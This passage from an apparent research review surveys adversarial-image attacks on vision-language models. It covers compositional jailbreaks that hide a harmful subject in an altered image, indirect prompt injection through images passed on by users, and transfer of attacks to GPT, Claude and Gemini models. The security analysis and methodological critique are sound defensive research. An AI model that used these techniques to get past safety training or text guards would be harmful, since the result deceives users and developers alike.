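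It is also unclear who judged the replies. The main text describes three volunteers who knew the scenario but not the question or the hidden subject. According to an appendix, the authors did all the labelling themselves and counted a reply as a success only if it directly answered the question, which nobody could judge without seeing the question. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't show that they were unaware of the question or the hidden subject.

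The lower rate on LLaMA-Adapter V2 may reflect weaker image understanding rather than greater safety. Shayegani and colleagues warn that it understands images much less well than LLaVA, because its developers trained it on fewer captioned images and skipped the stage that aligns images with text. If the model can't identify the object in a picture, it can't explain how to make that object, whether or not it would otherwise refuse.

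### What composition adds

Shayegani and colleagues call the attack compositional because the attacker can prepare images and questions separately and combine them freely. An attacker with ten images and ten questions can make a hundred different requests after optimising only the ten images.

They tested this with twelve requests adapted from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They replaced the name of the subject in each request with a reference to the objects in the picture, then paired the request with images that carried the subject of either drugs or weapons. They left out two pairings that made no sense. Success rates ranged from 77% to 98% on LLaVA and from 49% to 82% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The same kind of image therefore worked with requests for different things, such as a tutorial, a song or a social media campaign.

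The replies could also include harmful subjects that the target picture didn't show. In one example, the target showed only weapons, but LLaVA also produced racist material when asked different questions. Once the model had given a harmful answer, it often gave more when the attacker asked follow-up questions in text. These examples come from individual conversations, and Shayegani and colleagues don't report how often either effect occurred.

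They contrast their method with white-box attacks, which they say need a new optimisation for each combination of input and output. That overstates the difference, because the panda image from Qi and colleagues and the images from Bailey and colleagues worked with requests that the researchers hadn't used to make them. The more important difference is that the image in the compositional attack carries the harmful subject, whereas in those jailbreaks the user still typed the harmful request. The typed question can then be as innocent as "How do I make this?", and a text guard that checks only the question has no basis for blocking it.

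This only works if the question is innocent, and some of the twelve adapted requests are not. Several mention dangerous behaviour or avoiding detection, so a text guard might flag them even without access to the image. Shayegani and colleagues didn't put a guard in front of either model, so they didn't measure how many of their questions would have got through.

A caption from a model with the same encoder might expose the hidden subject of an altered image. When asked to describe an altered image whose target was a man riding a bike, LLaVA described the man and the bike.

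### When the user is the victim

The attacker can also be a third party who posts an altered image on a website or sends it as an email attachment, so that an honest user passes it to an assistant along with an ordinary request. Shayegani and colleagues call this indirect hidden prompt injection and tested it with three everyday tasks: writing a cover letter, a message about buying groceries, and an email asking for a day off. They counted an attack as successful when the model did the task but included the attacker's hidden content in the result.

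The experiments used nine images per task and 1,350 queries in all. With combined targets, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on LLaVA, the more capable model, and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. When it failed on LLaMA-Adapter V2, the model had often ignored the picture, or ignored the request and just described the picture. Shayegani and colleagues attribute these failures partly to LLaMA-Adapter V2's smaller language model, which followed instructions less well.

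The attack was much less effective when the hidden content was a command. The target pictures contained written instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, and the user asked the model to read the text in the image. The attack succeeded only if the model read the instruction and obeyed it. With its output randomness turned down, LLaVA obeyed two of the four instructions 62% and 79% of the time. At a normal level of randomness, those rates fell to 12% and 21%. The other two instructions never got above 14% on LLaVA, and no instruction got above 12% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

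Shayegani and colleagues offer two explanations. CLIP learned mostly from pictures of physical objects, so its embeddings represent a bicycle better than an abstract instruction. Developers also train VLMs to describe pictures rather than follow instructions in them. Even when the researchers used an undisguised picture of an instruction, the model was much more likely to read it out than to follow it, so a disguised copy can't be expected to work better.

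Embedding-space attacks give the attacker less control over the model's output than pixel-space attacks do. Bailey and colleagues could make LLaVA send a fixed sentence or leak a message almost every time, because they optimised the image for exactly that output. An embedding-space attacker can choose what the model sees, but the response depends on the user's question and the model's usual behaviour.

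### The same idea on newer models

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) applied embedding matching to four small open VLMs from later generations, but didn't attempt jailbreaks. They paired 1,000 photos with randomly chosen target photos and altered each original until its embedding approached the target's. Then they asked the VLM to describe the altered photo in one sentence, and a separate language model judged whether that description matched the target's. In a second test, they only pushed the embedding away from the original photo's, and counted any description with a different meaning as a success.

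The table gives budgets on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 steps out of 255, and 0.20 is 51 steps, which is enough to be visible in many photos.

| Model | Chosen description, 0.05 | Chosen description, 0.10 | Chosen description, 0.20 | Any wrong description, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2 | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
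| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

It is much easier to make these models describe an image wrongly than to make them give a chosen wrong description. The compositional attack needs the chosen description, because the vague question becomes harmful only if the model recognises the intended subject in the image. The relevant figures here are therefore the success rates of 2% to 41% for chosen descriptions, rather than the 93% and above for any wrong description. The higher figures may also be somewhat inflated. The results include no comparison with random noise, which would show how often the judge finds a different meaning in two descriptions when nobody has attacked the image.

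Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks, whose success rate stayed at about 2% as the budget grew. But their search may have been too weak. The same may be true of Fox and colleagues' attack on Llama 3.2 Vision, which showed a similar pattern. They ran the same number of steps for every model, and they note that they had to adapt the attack to each model because each gives access to different layers of its encoder. Matching the wrong layer or stopping too early would produce a low success rate even if the model were not robust. The encoder is clearly sensitive to small changes, since the same model gave a wrong description 93% of the time in the other test.

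These rates are far below the 87% that Shayegani and colleagues reported on LLaVA, but the experiments differ too much to show that newer models resist the attack better. Shayegani and colleagues optimised each image until the embeddings converged, with no clipping step, and judged whether a reply was harmful. Zini and colleagues enforced a budget, stopped after a fixed number of steps and required a matching description. Neither group ran the compositional jailbreak on the newer models.

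The saving in computation is clearer. The vision encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these four models, so a gradient through the encoder alone takes much less computation than one through the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues made an image this way in about 100 seconds, while a search through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. An attacker with the whole model's weights might therefore still choose to attack only the encoder.

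### What "black-box" leaves out

Zini and colleagues call their attack white-box because they have full access to the vision encoder. Shayegani and colleagues call theirs "black-box", which suggests an outsider who knows nothing about the target, although they have the same access to the encoder they are attacking.

An attacker could realistically have access to only the encoder when a company puts a public encoder in front of a private language model, which is the situation Shayegani and colleagues warn about. They didn't test that situation, because LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 are both open. The closed systems in their paper, Google Bard and Microsoft Bing, followed instructions written legibly in an image, which requires no access to an encoder.

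If the company's encoder is private, the argument for why the attack works no longer holds. Call the private encoder J. The attacker can use a public encoder I to make I(x′) almost equal to I(x*), but the language model receives vectors from J, which can be quite different for the two images. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an attack on a model with an unknown encoder succeeds only if the altered image changes J's output and that change carries through the projection and the language model to alter the answer.

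To measure how much an attack weakens when the target model doesn't use a CLIP encoder, researchers prepared images on a public CLIP encoder at a budget of 8/255 and counted how often each model described them wrongly. An earlier method, VT-Attack, succeeded 46% of the time on LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, and 31% and 32% on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which don't. The researchers' own method concentrates the changes on the parts of the picture that a caption would mention. It raised the rates to 55%, 39% and 41% but left a similar gap. The models also differ in other ways, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

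These rates also include any wrong description. A compositional attacker has to convey a particular subject, and the results from Zini and colleagues suggest that this is far harder, even with the right encoder.

Zhao and colleagues tried to make models produce particular descriptions, but their attack had little effect on LLaVA. They used public encoders such as CLIP as surrogates and limited pixel changes to 8/255. The similarity between LLaVA's answers and the target text rose only from 0.388 with clean images to 0.400 with altered ones. For BLIP, the same kind of attack raised it from 0.450 to 0.755, so the outcome depends heavily on the target model.

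An attacker who can query the target repeatedly can recover some of this loss. Zhao and colleagues sent the model many copies of an altered image, each with random noise added, and checked which replies came closer to the target text. They averaged over the copies to estimate the gradient without access to the model's weights. This raised the score on LLaVA to 0.542 but took about 800 queries per image. A company that hosts a model could notice or limit that many near-identical requests.

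A developer who fine-tunes a public encoder falls between these cases. Shayegani and colleagues relied on LLaVA's developers having left CLIP unchanged. If the developers had trained it further, J would start out identical to I and become less like it as training continued. The altered image might soon stop working, because the attacker tuned its pixels to the exact weights of I, or it might keep working, because J would retain most of what encoder I had learned. Neither Shayegani and colleagues nor Zini and colleagues tested this. Researchers could test it directly by fine-tuning one encoder in stages and trying the same images after each stage.

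Keeping an encoder private probably makes the compositional attack harder, but developers can't rely on it to stop embedding-space attacks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had no access to any part of GPT-4o, but images they prepared on three CLIP encoders at once made it give wrong descriptions 80% of the time.

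## Transfer experiments between open models

Bailey and colleagues couldn't get their fixed-sentence images to transfer between two open models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer among more than 40 open models. The images jailbroke every model the team attacked directly and almost no others.

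### A search across 40 models

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that combine different vision encoders with different language models. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 18 more by pairing each of six recent language models with each of three encoder set-ups: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2. All six language models had already had safety training, but some of the older ones in the suite had not. None of the VLMs had any safety training after their developers joined the encoders to the language models.

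The researchers wanted universal jailbreaks, meaning single images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They used the white-box objective described earlier, summed over sets of typed requests paired with compliant replies. The largest set had 48,000 pairs on 51 topics. They put no limit on how much the pixels could change.

The researchers measured success in two ways. The first was the loss on requests they hadn't used in the optimisation, which is quick to compute but misses harmful replies that differ from the expected wording. For the second, Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how much it would help someone with harmful aims, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. They also tried two existing safety classifiers but dropped them because the classifiers' verdicts often differed from the researchers' own judgements.

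Researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded within 500 optimisation steps, and safety training in the language model didn't slow the attacks. Images optimised against one model had little or no effect on the others, even those that shared its image encoder or language model.

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer better when optimised against several surrogate models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models it was optimised against, but none outside that group. Attacking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as attacking one.

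They suggest that the search has too much freedom. By their count, a 512-by-512 image has about 10^2,000,000 possible versions, so the search can find one that works on eight models without exploiting any weakness those models share with a ninth. If this is right, adding a few more unrelated surrogates wouldn't help much.

### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues then made the task easier. They attacked one VLM and tested the resulting image on others with the same encoder, the same language model and the same random starting weights in the projection. Each target differed from the attacked model in one aspect of its training.

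| How the target differed | Rating without the attack | Rating with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Two more passes over the same data | about 30% | about 40% |
| A first stage that trained only the projection | not given | no transfer |

The rating reached about 87.5% on the attacked model itself. These percentages are average ratings, so a rise to 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the replies were harmful.

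In the last and most informative row, the attacked model's projection and language model trained together from the start. The target's projection first trained alone, with the language model fixed, as in LLaVA's original recipe, and then the two trained together. The first stage mainly gave the projection a different starting point for joint training, but this was enough to stop the transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues take this to suggest that the link between encoder and language model matters a great deal.

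Schaeffer and colleagues had more success when they optimised one image against several near-copies of the target. With eight near-copies, the ratings came close to the maximum on every target except the one with the extra training stage. They call the near-copies "highly similar" to the target but admit they have no mathematical definition of the term.

An outsider would struggle to make eight near-copies of a closed model, because they would need its components, its training data and its projection's starting weights. A company that lightly fine-tunes an open VLM is more exposed, since every attacker has access to the original. Further training gives some protection even then, as two more passes over the data removed most of the image's effect.

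### Two networks with the same outputs

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why text jailbreaks often transfer between models while these images don't. They distinguish a data-space attack, which changes the input that every model receives, from a representation-space attack, which changes the numbers inside one model. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks transfer only if the models arrange their internal numbers in similar ways.

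In the embedding-space attack in the previous section, the attacker uses the embedding as a target but changes only pixels, so it isn't a representation-space attack in this literal sense. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a similar approach for image classifiers, which alters pixels to shift their hidden features. This approach beat competition-winning methods by more than 30% on measures of targeted attack.

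As a toy example, suppose two small networks each decide whether to give out a restaurant's sauce recipe. Each computes two hidden numbers from the customer's message, turns them into a score, and gives out the recipe if the score is above 2. Network B's hidden numbers hold the same information as network A's, but with the coordinates rotated by a quarter turn.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
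| Hidden numbers for a message | (1, 4) | (4, −1) |
| Rule for the score | the first number | minus the second number |
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Score after adding 3 to the first hidden number | 4 | 1 |
| Score after rewording the message so that A's hidden numbers become (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Networks A and B give the same score as each other for every message, so a rewording that gets the recipe from A also gets it from B. Adding 3 to the first hidden number works only on A, because B's score doesn't depend on its first number.

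Gupta and colleagues prove this for any number of hidden coordinates. Let h be network A's hidden vector and w its weights, so that its score is w·h. Network B holds Q⁻¹h, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and uses the weights Qᵀw, which give the same score. If an attacker adds a shift δ to the hidden vector, the scores change by:

network A: w·δ

network B: w·(Qδ)

The best shift of a given length against A points in the direction of w. The fraction of its effect that carries over to B is then

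R = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For the quarter turn in the example, R is 0. For a half turn it would be −1, and the shift would lower B's score by as much as it raised A's.

If Q is random, the shift is as likely to lower B's score as to raise it. The average size of R is about √(2/πH), where H is the number of hidden coordinates. With 5,120 coordinates, the length of LLaVA-1.5's token vectors, the average is about 1.1%. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than one in 60 billion. Gupta and colleagues write that the magnitude of the harm falls exponentially as H grows. But by their formula, the average magnitude falls in proportion to 1/√H, and only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially.

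### Tests on trained networks

As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, independently trained networks differ by more than a rotation, so the proof can only suggest what to look for. They tested the idea on three kinds of model.

The researchers trained ten copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random initialization. They searched for a single change that would make the classifier label 20 pictures of one class as another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies they hadn't attacked. Changes to a hidden layer rarely worked on the other copies, and attacking more copies at once didn't help. Changes to the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the copies had diverged least there.

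For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a set of vectors, which need not match any real token, that the attacker inserts directly into the model ahead of the typed request. They optimised soft prompts on eight models and tried each one on other models with vectors of the same length. The prompts seldom made those models' replies more harmful. The attack was also unstable on the models it was optimised for, so some of the prompts were weak even on those models.

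Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, made by fine-tuning it for up to 800 steps on three datasets. Many prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one attacked. To compare the models' internal vectors, the researchers fed the same texts to each pair and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was above 0.9 for pairs of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed models.

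A second measure, CKA, compares how each model arranges the texts relative to one another. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, but some independent pairs also scored above or close to 0.99. This fits the theory, because rotation doesn't affect CKA. Networks A and B in the toy example would have a CKA of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0. A high CKA alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a fixed hidden shift will transfer.

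The fine-tuned models are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because 800 steps of fine-tuning leave most of a model almost unchanged. The attack may have transferred because the models were nearly the same in every respect, rather than because their internal vectors lined up.

Gupta and colleagues first tested text attacks on VLMs. They used the GCG method to optimise a typed suffix on two Prismatic models at a time, then tried it on 14 others without giving any of them an image. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100% across the other models. Transfer seemed stronger between models from the same language-model family, while the choice of vision encoder made little difference, which is unsurprising because the encoder had no image to process. The test shows that text jailbreaks can still work after a language model is converted into a VLM, but it is hardly a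 fair comparison of text and image attacks.

To find where the VLMs diverge, they then compared the models' internal vectors for 100 small photos at several stages of processing. Just after the projection, no two VLMs had similar vectors for the same photo. By the language model's last layer, VLMs built on the same language model had similar vectors again.

Gupta and colleagues found that attacks transferred when they skipped the encoder and projection and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. They conclude that the projection blocks the transfer of ordinary image attacks. This result is hard to reconcile with the soft prompts, which are also vectors inserted into the language model but failed to transfer between independent models. The two results would be consistent if the VLMs in this test shared a language model or had closely related ones. Someone who can only upload images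 could not carry out this attack.

### Why pixels might not count as shared input

An altered image is arguably a data-space attack, because every VLM receives the same pixels. Rotating a VLM's hidden coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would not change its answers to any image, including adversarial ones.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the actual input data for a VLM's language model, while an image acts more like a direct change to the model's internal activations. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that text enters through a shared tokenizer, while images pass through projections that differ between models.

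This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because each language model also has its own lookup table for tokens, and text attacks still transfer. Training may explain the difference better. Language models are trained on many examples of the same common tokens, so they learn to use them in similar ways. An optimised image can produce vectors unlike those of any training picture, and nothing in training makes two models respond to such vectors alike. But this doesn't explain why pixel attacks transfer between classifiers, which could also classify unfamiliar images differently.

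The attacker's aim may also matter. Images that make a model give a chosen wrong description, for example, transfer to commercial models far more often than these universal jailbreaks transfer between open ones. Gupta and colleagues list three ways in which studies that report transfer differ from theirs. Some put recognisable harmful content in the picture, some measure general toxicity instead of compliance with requests, and some optimise for one target output at a time. They say it's unclear which of these differences explains the transfer.

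These failures also don't cover the compositional attack from *Jailbreak in Pieces*. Prismatic models that share an encoder produce the same encoder vectors from an altered image, so if an attack fails to transfer between them, the cause must be in the projection or the language model. The compositional attack aims for vectors that a real picture would produce, and every projection learned to handle those. It should therefore transfer better between models with the same encoder, although neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested it.

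### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) estimates the gradient from the model's responses, as Zhao and colleagues did. The attacker measures the loss with a faint random pattern added to the image, then with the same pattern subtracted from it. If the loss is 5.2 with the pattern added and 5.4 with it subtracted, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the pattern, then repeats the test with a new pattern.

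Each comparison gives information about only one random direction, so the method needs tens of thousands of queries. Guan and colleagues took 22 to 55 hours per image, compared with 3 to 9 hours for the white-box attack by Qi and colleagues, but used less memory. They call the method black-box because it needs no access to the weights. However, it does need the probability that the model assigns to a chosen harmful text, which a service that returns only written answers doesn't provide.

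When changes to the image were unlimited, human judges counted 83% of attacks as successful on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. Each rate comes from 100 harmful requests sent to the same model the researchers had used to make the image.

They measured transfer differently, using the same 1,225 toxic-continuation prompts as Qi and colleagues and counting the outputs that Perspective rated above 0.5 on at least one of six toxic attributes. The table shows the highest rate among four perturbation budgets for each pair of models.

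| Model used to make the image | Toxic outputs from MiniGPT-4 | From InstructBLIP | From LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.1% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.7% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA | 47.8% | 63.1% | 61.4% |

Guan and colleagues call this strong transfer, and the rise on LLaVA from 9% to over 61% is large. An image produced on MiniGPT-4 with Qi and colleagues' white-box method raised LLaVA's rate only to 18%.

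On InstructBLIP and LLaVA, it made almost no difference which model the researchers had used to make the image. Images made on MiniGPT-4 did as well as images made on the target model itself. An attack that exploits the details of one model should work best on that model, so these rates look more like the effect of some property that all the images share, such as visible noise. A test with random noise of the same strength would check this, but the results don't include one.

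Guan and colleagues report the same no-attack rates for MiniGPT-4 as Qi and colleagues on four types of harmful instruction. They probably reused the earlier figures as baselines, so part of the measured increase could come from differences between the two set-ups.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who counted a reply as a success only if it would help someone do harm. A rude continuation of a rude prompt would score high on Perspective but low on their scale.

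Schaeffer and colleagues criticise an earlier claim of successful transfer by Niu and others. That study counted a reply as a success if it didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase, and it gave no success rates for unaltered images. It reported a success rate of about 25% for LLaVA, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw from their own models without an attack. When they sent LLaVA the request from the study's printed example of a transferred jailbreak, with no image, the model gave almost the same harmful answer.

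### What controlled experiments can isolate

With open models, researchers can change one thing at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues could trace a failure to a single extra training stage because they knew everything else about the two models. When an image fails on a commercial model, an outsider can't tell whether the cause is a different encoder, the way the service resizes pictures, a hidden guard or stronger refusal training. Open models also let researchers confirm that the image works on the surrogate and measure how often the target complies without an attack.

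This control makes the experiments less realistic. The largest VLMs tested had 13 billion parameters, and nearly all had LLaVA's basic design of separately trained parts. Gupta and colleagues note that most large commercial models train on images and text together from an early stage. They cite a 2024 study by Rando and others that found poor transfer between some open models of that kind, but they didn't test any themselves.

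Schaeffer and colleagues say limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Their results cover the standard attack of 2024, and a method designed for transfer might do better.

Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If that research and their own theory are right, attacks should transfer more easily between large models than between the small ones they tested.

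## Tests on commercial models: published black-box success rates

Most attacks on closed commercial models use images prepared on open ones. Jailbreak images rarely transferred between the open models in the last section, but researchers report high success rates on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, mainly for attacks that change how a model describes an image.

Four recent studies cover the three aims an attacker can have. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called GGS to make models misidentify photos. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces O-Attack, which makes models describe a scene of the attacker's choice. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial models with thousands of ready-made jailbreaks, and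 one of its five attack types uses perturbed images. The networking company Cisco perturbed images of text that models had failed to read or had refused to obey.

The table groups their results by aim and includes the original claim for M-Attack, the 2025 method from the first section. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Aim | Study | Models | Budget | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
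| Any wrong description | Niu and colleagues, November 2025 | Five GPT, Gemini and Claude models | 16/255 | Photos still identified correctly | Fell from 79.2% to 47.5% |
| Any wrong answer | Nie and colleagues, September 2026 | Six models | 16/255 | Questions still answered correctly | Fell from 60.7% to 16.1% |
| Chosen wrong description | M-Attack's own paper, 2025 | GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o1 | – | Language model compares descriptions | Over 90% |
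| Chosen wrong description | M-Attack, retested by Nie and colleagues | Ten models | 16/255 | Similarity score above 0.5 | 36.2% |
| Chosen wrong description | FOA-Attack, retested by Nie and colleagues | The same ten | 16/255 | Similarity score above 0.5 | 44.0% |
| Chosen wrong description | O-Attack, Nie and colleagues | The same ten | 16/255 | Similarity score above 0.5 | 77.1% |
| Jailbreak, with reworded text | Gallivanone and colleagues, June 2026 | Six GPT, Claude and Gemini models | – | Harm classifier | 7.9% to 49.1% |
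| Jailbreak, with an image of text | Cisco, 2026 | GPT-4o | About 32/255 | GPT-4o as judge | Rose from 0% to 16% (rotated text) |
| Jailbreak, with an image of text | Cisco, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 32/255 | GPT-4o as judge | Rose from 0% to 28% (blurred text) |

These rates all come from outside researchers, who don't compare them with the developers' own tests. Each rate also applies only to the version tested. Nie and colleagues use "Gemini 3.1" to mean a preview of Flash-Lite and "Claude 4.6" to mean Sonnet. Their main results are for "Grok 4.3", but their list of exact versions gives Grok 4.1 Fast. They warn that a service can change while keeping the same name, and that results for one version don't carry over to others in the same family.

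### Any wrong description

Niu and colleagues (not the Niu group that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised) started with 1,000 photos and used three ordinary image classifiers, with no language component, as surrogates. Even so, the altered photos lowered GPT-4o's rate of correct identification from 77% to 43%, Gemini Pro's from 86% to 61% and Claude Sonnet's from 68% to 40%. On average, the five models tested lost 40% of their correct answers. The results don't include the release versions of Gemini and Claude.

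Noise alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because a well-known 2018 method with the same 16/255 budget lowered the average only from 79% to 75%.

GGS does better because it looks for perturbations that still work when the model changes slightly. Suppose an attacker can adjust one number. On the surrogate, setting it to 5 raises the model's error to 10, but 4 or 6 raises it only to 2. Any setting from 10 to 16 raises the error to 8. An attacker maximising error on the surrogate picks 5. If the target behaves like the surrogate shifted by one, a setting of 5 gives an error of only 2, while 13 still gives 8. GGS finds such plateaus by averaging the gradients at several nearby points before each step.

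The images from Nie and colleagues did more damage, although they were designed to make a model give a description the attacker chose. The researchers asked six models questions about the original photos but showed them the altered ones. Accuracy fell from 70% to 22% on GPT-5.4 and from 45% to 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The surrogates may account for much of the difference. Nie and colleagues used CLIP encoders, as did Zhang, Bai and colleagues in their attack on GPT-4o. CLIP learned from captions, so its embeddings should be closer to what a VLM needs to describe a picture than those of a classifier trained only to assign labels. The studies also used different photos, questions and models, so this comparison can't show how much the surrogates mattered.

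### A description the attacker chose

The title of the M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90%. The attacker alters a photo until its crops have nearly the same embeddings as crops of a chosen target picture on three CLIP encoders at once. FOA-Attack, also from 2025, adds a comparison between individual patches of the two pictures. O-Attack uses the same three encoders as M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which makes the comparison between the methods fairer.

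Nie and colleagues took 1,000 photos and gave each one a randomly chosen target. The table shows their results for three models.

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | FOA-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% | 53% |

Across all ten models, O-Attack's success rate ranged from 62% on MiMo V2.5 to 86% on Grok. The best competing method, M-Attack-V2, averaged 65.5%, so O-Attack's gain over it is much smaller than its gain over the original M-Attack.

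Nie and colleagues call all ten models commercial, but elsewhere in the paper they list four of them (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight. The attack didn't use those weights, and leaving these models out wouldn't weaken the result, since the average success rate for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok alone is 81%.

M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o in its own paper, but only 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 in another team's test. Some of the drop may reflect better robustness, since the attack is the same and the model is newer. But the two teams may have set different thresholds for success, and the threshold alone can change a rate several-fold, as the first section showed. O-Attack also reached 77% on GPT-5.4 with the same surrogates and budget, so M-Attack's lower rate shows at most that GPT-5.4 resists one older method.

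To judge success, Nie and colleagues had each model describe both the altered photo and the target picture. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Its instructions were to ignore fine details and to give scores between 0.5 and 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave things out.

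Matches by chance are rare on this measure. Two older attacks that Nie and colleagues tested averaged only 2.1% and 0.6% on the ten models.

But it accepts partial success. When a photo of a toy fire engine was altered to match geese on water, most models described ducks or geese beside a colourful dock or boat, mixing the two pictures. Gemini called the image a surreal composite with a duck superimposed on a toy-like structure. When a photo of a motorboat was altered to match sheep in a field, Claude described three sheep in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The average similarity score across the ten models was 0.65, and at the strictest thresholds the success rate on many models was close to zero.

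The smaller-budget results are less certain than the main ones. They are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images per model, so a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points. The attack still depends on fairly large changes to the image. For six of the models, the average success rate fell from 81% at 16/255 to 48% at 8/255, and on Kimi K2.5 the rate fell from 80% to 25%.

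The headline rate may also be slightly too high. O-Attack adds random variation to its surrogates during the search, and Nie and colleagues compared several schedules for increasing or reducing it. The schedule they adopted scored 81% on six commercial models, while the alternatives scored 73% to 76%. If they chose it because of these scores, they partly tuned the attack to the models they tested it on, and testing it on new models would give a less biased estimate.

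Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently lower the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. They say that reasoning can amplify the error, but if each rate comes from about 100 images, a six-point rise could be chance. If the model reasons from its image vectors, it makes sense that more reasoning didn't help much. When an attack makes those vectors represent geese, further reasoning mostly adds detail about geese.

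Similar images also led both models to pass most unsafe pictures as safe when acting as content moderators.

### Why matching meaning transfers

Different encoders represent images differently, but all of them have to separate pictures of geese from pictures of fire engines, or the VLMs built on them couldn't describe either. An attacker can move a photo's embedding towards those of goose pictures by exploiting a quirk of one encoder, which probably won't work on another, or by adding faint traces of the features that encoders in general use to recognise geese.

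Optimising a perturbation against several encoders at once favours features they share, because a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one encoder rarely works on the others. Random crops help in a similar way, because the perturbation has to work when the encoder receives only part of the image.

O-Attack also penalises disagreement between encoders. In simplified form, it looks for the image with the highest value of

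score = (average similarity to the target) − λ · (variance of the similarities)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one altered photo has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three encoders, and another has 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7. The variance is 0.08 for the first photo and 0 for the second, so with λ = 1 their scores are 0.62 and 0.70, and the attack prefers the photo that works equally well on every encoder.

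Nie and colleagues show when this preference should help on a new model. If the new model's similarity to the target is a weighted average of the surrogates' similarities, then

similarity on the new model ≥ μ − √κ · σ

where μ is the average on the surrogates, σ is the standard deviation, and κ measures how far the weights are from equal. With κ = 1, the guaranteed minimum is 0.42 for the uneven photo and 0.70 for the even one.

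The proof depends on the new model behaving like a mixture of the surrogates, which nobody can check for a closed model. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result a rationale for transfer rather than a guarantee.

Their experiments support this more directly. O-Attack's average success on six models fell from 81% to 60% when it used one encoder instead of three. They also matched several of each encoder's later layers instead of only the last, because the last layer may reflect more of that encoder's peculiarities. In a version of the attack without random variation, this raised average success from 61% to 71%.

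A written description of the target also helped, as removing it lowered the full attack's average from 81% to 64%. Shayegani and colleagues found that text targets almost never worked on LLaVA, but they used text alone. O-Attack combines text with a target picture, which may keep the altered photo's embedding close to those of real pictures.

When Nie and colleagues amplified the perturbations, O-Attack's contained recognisable outlines of the target, while those of three older methods looked more like fragments and irregular noise. The altered photo may therefore work partly by containing a second picture too faint for most people to notice. That would explain both the transfer and the mixed descriptions, but the amplified pictures cover only three examples.

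### Jailbreaks that include a perturbed image

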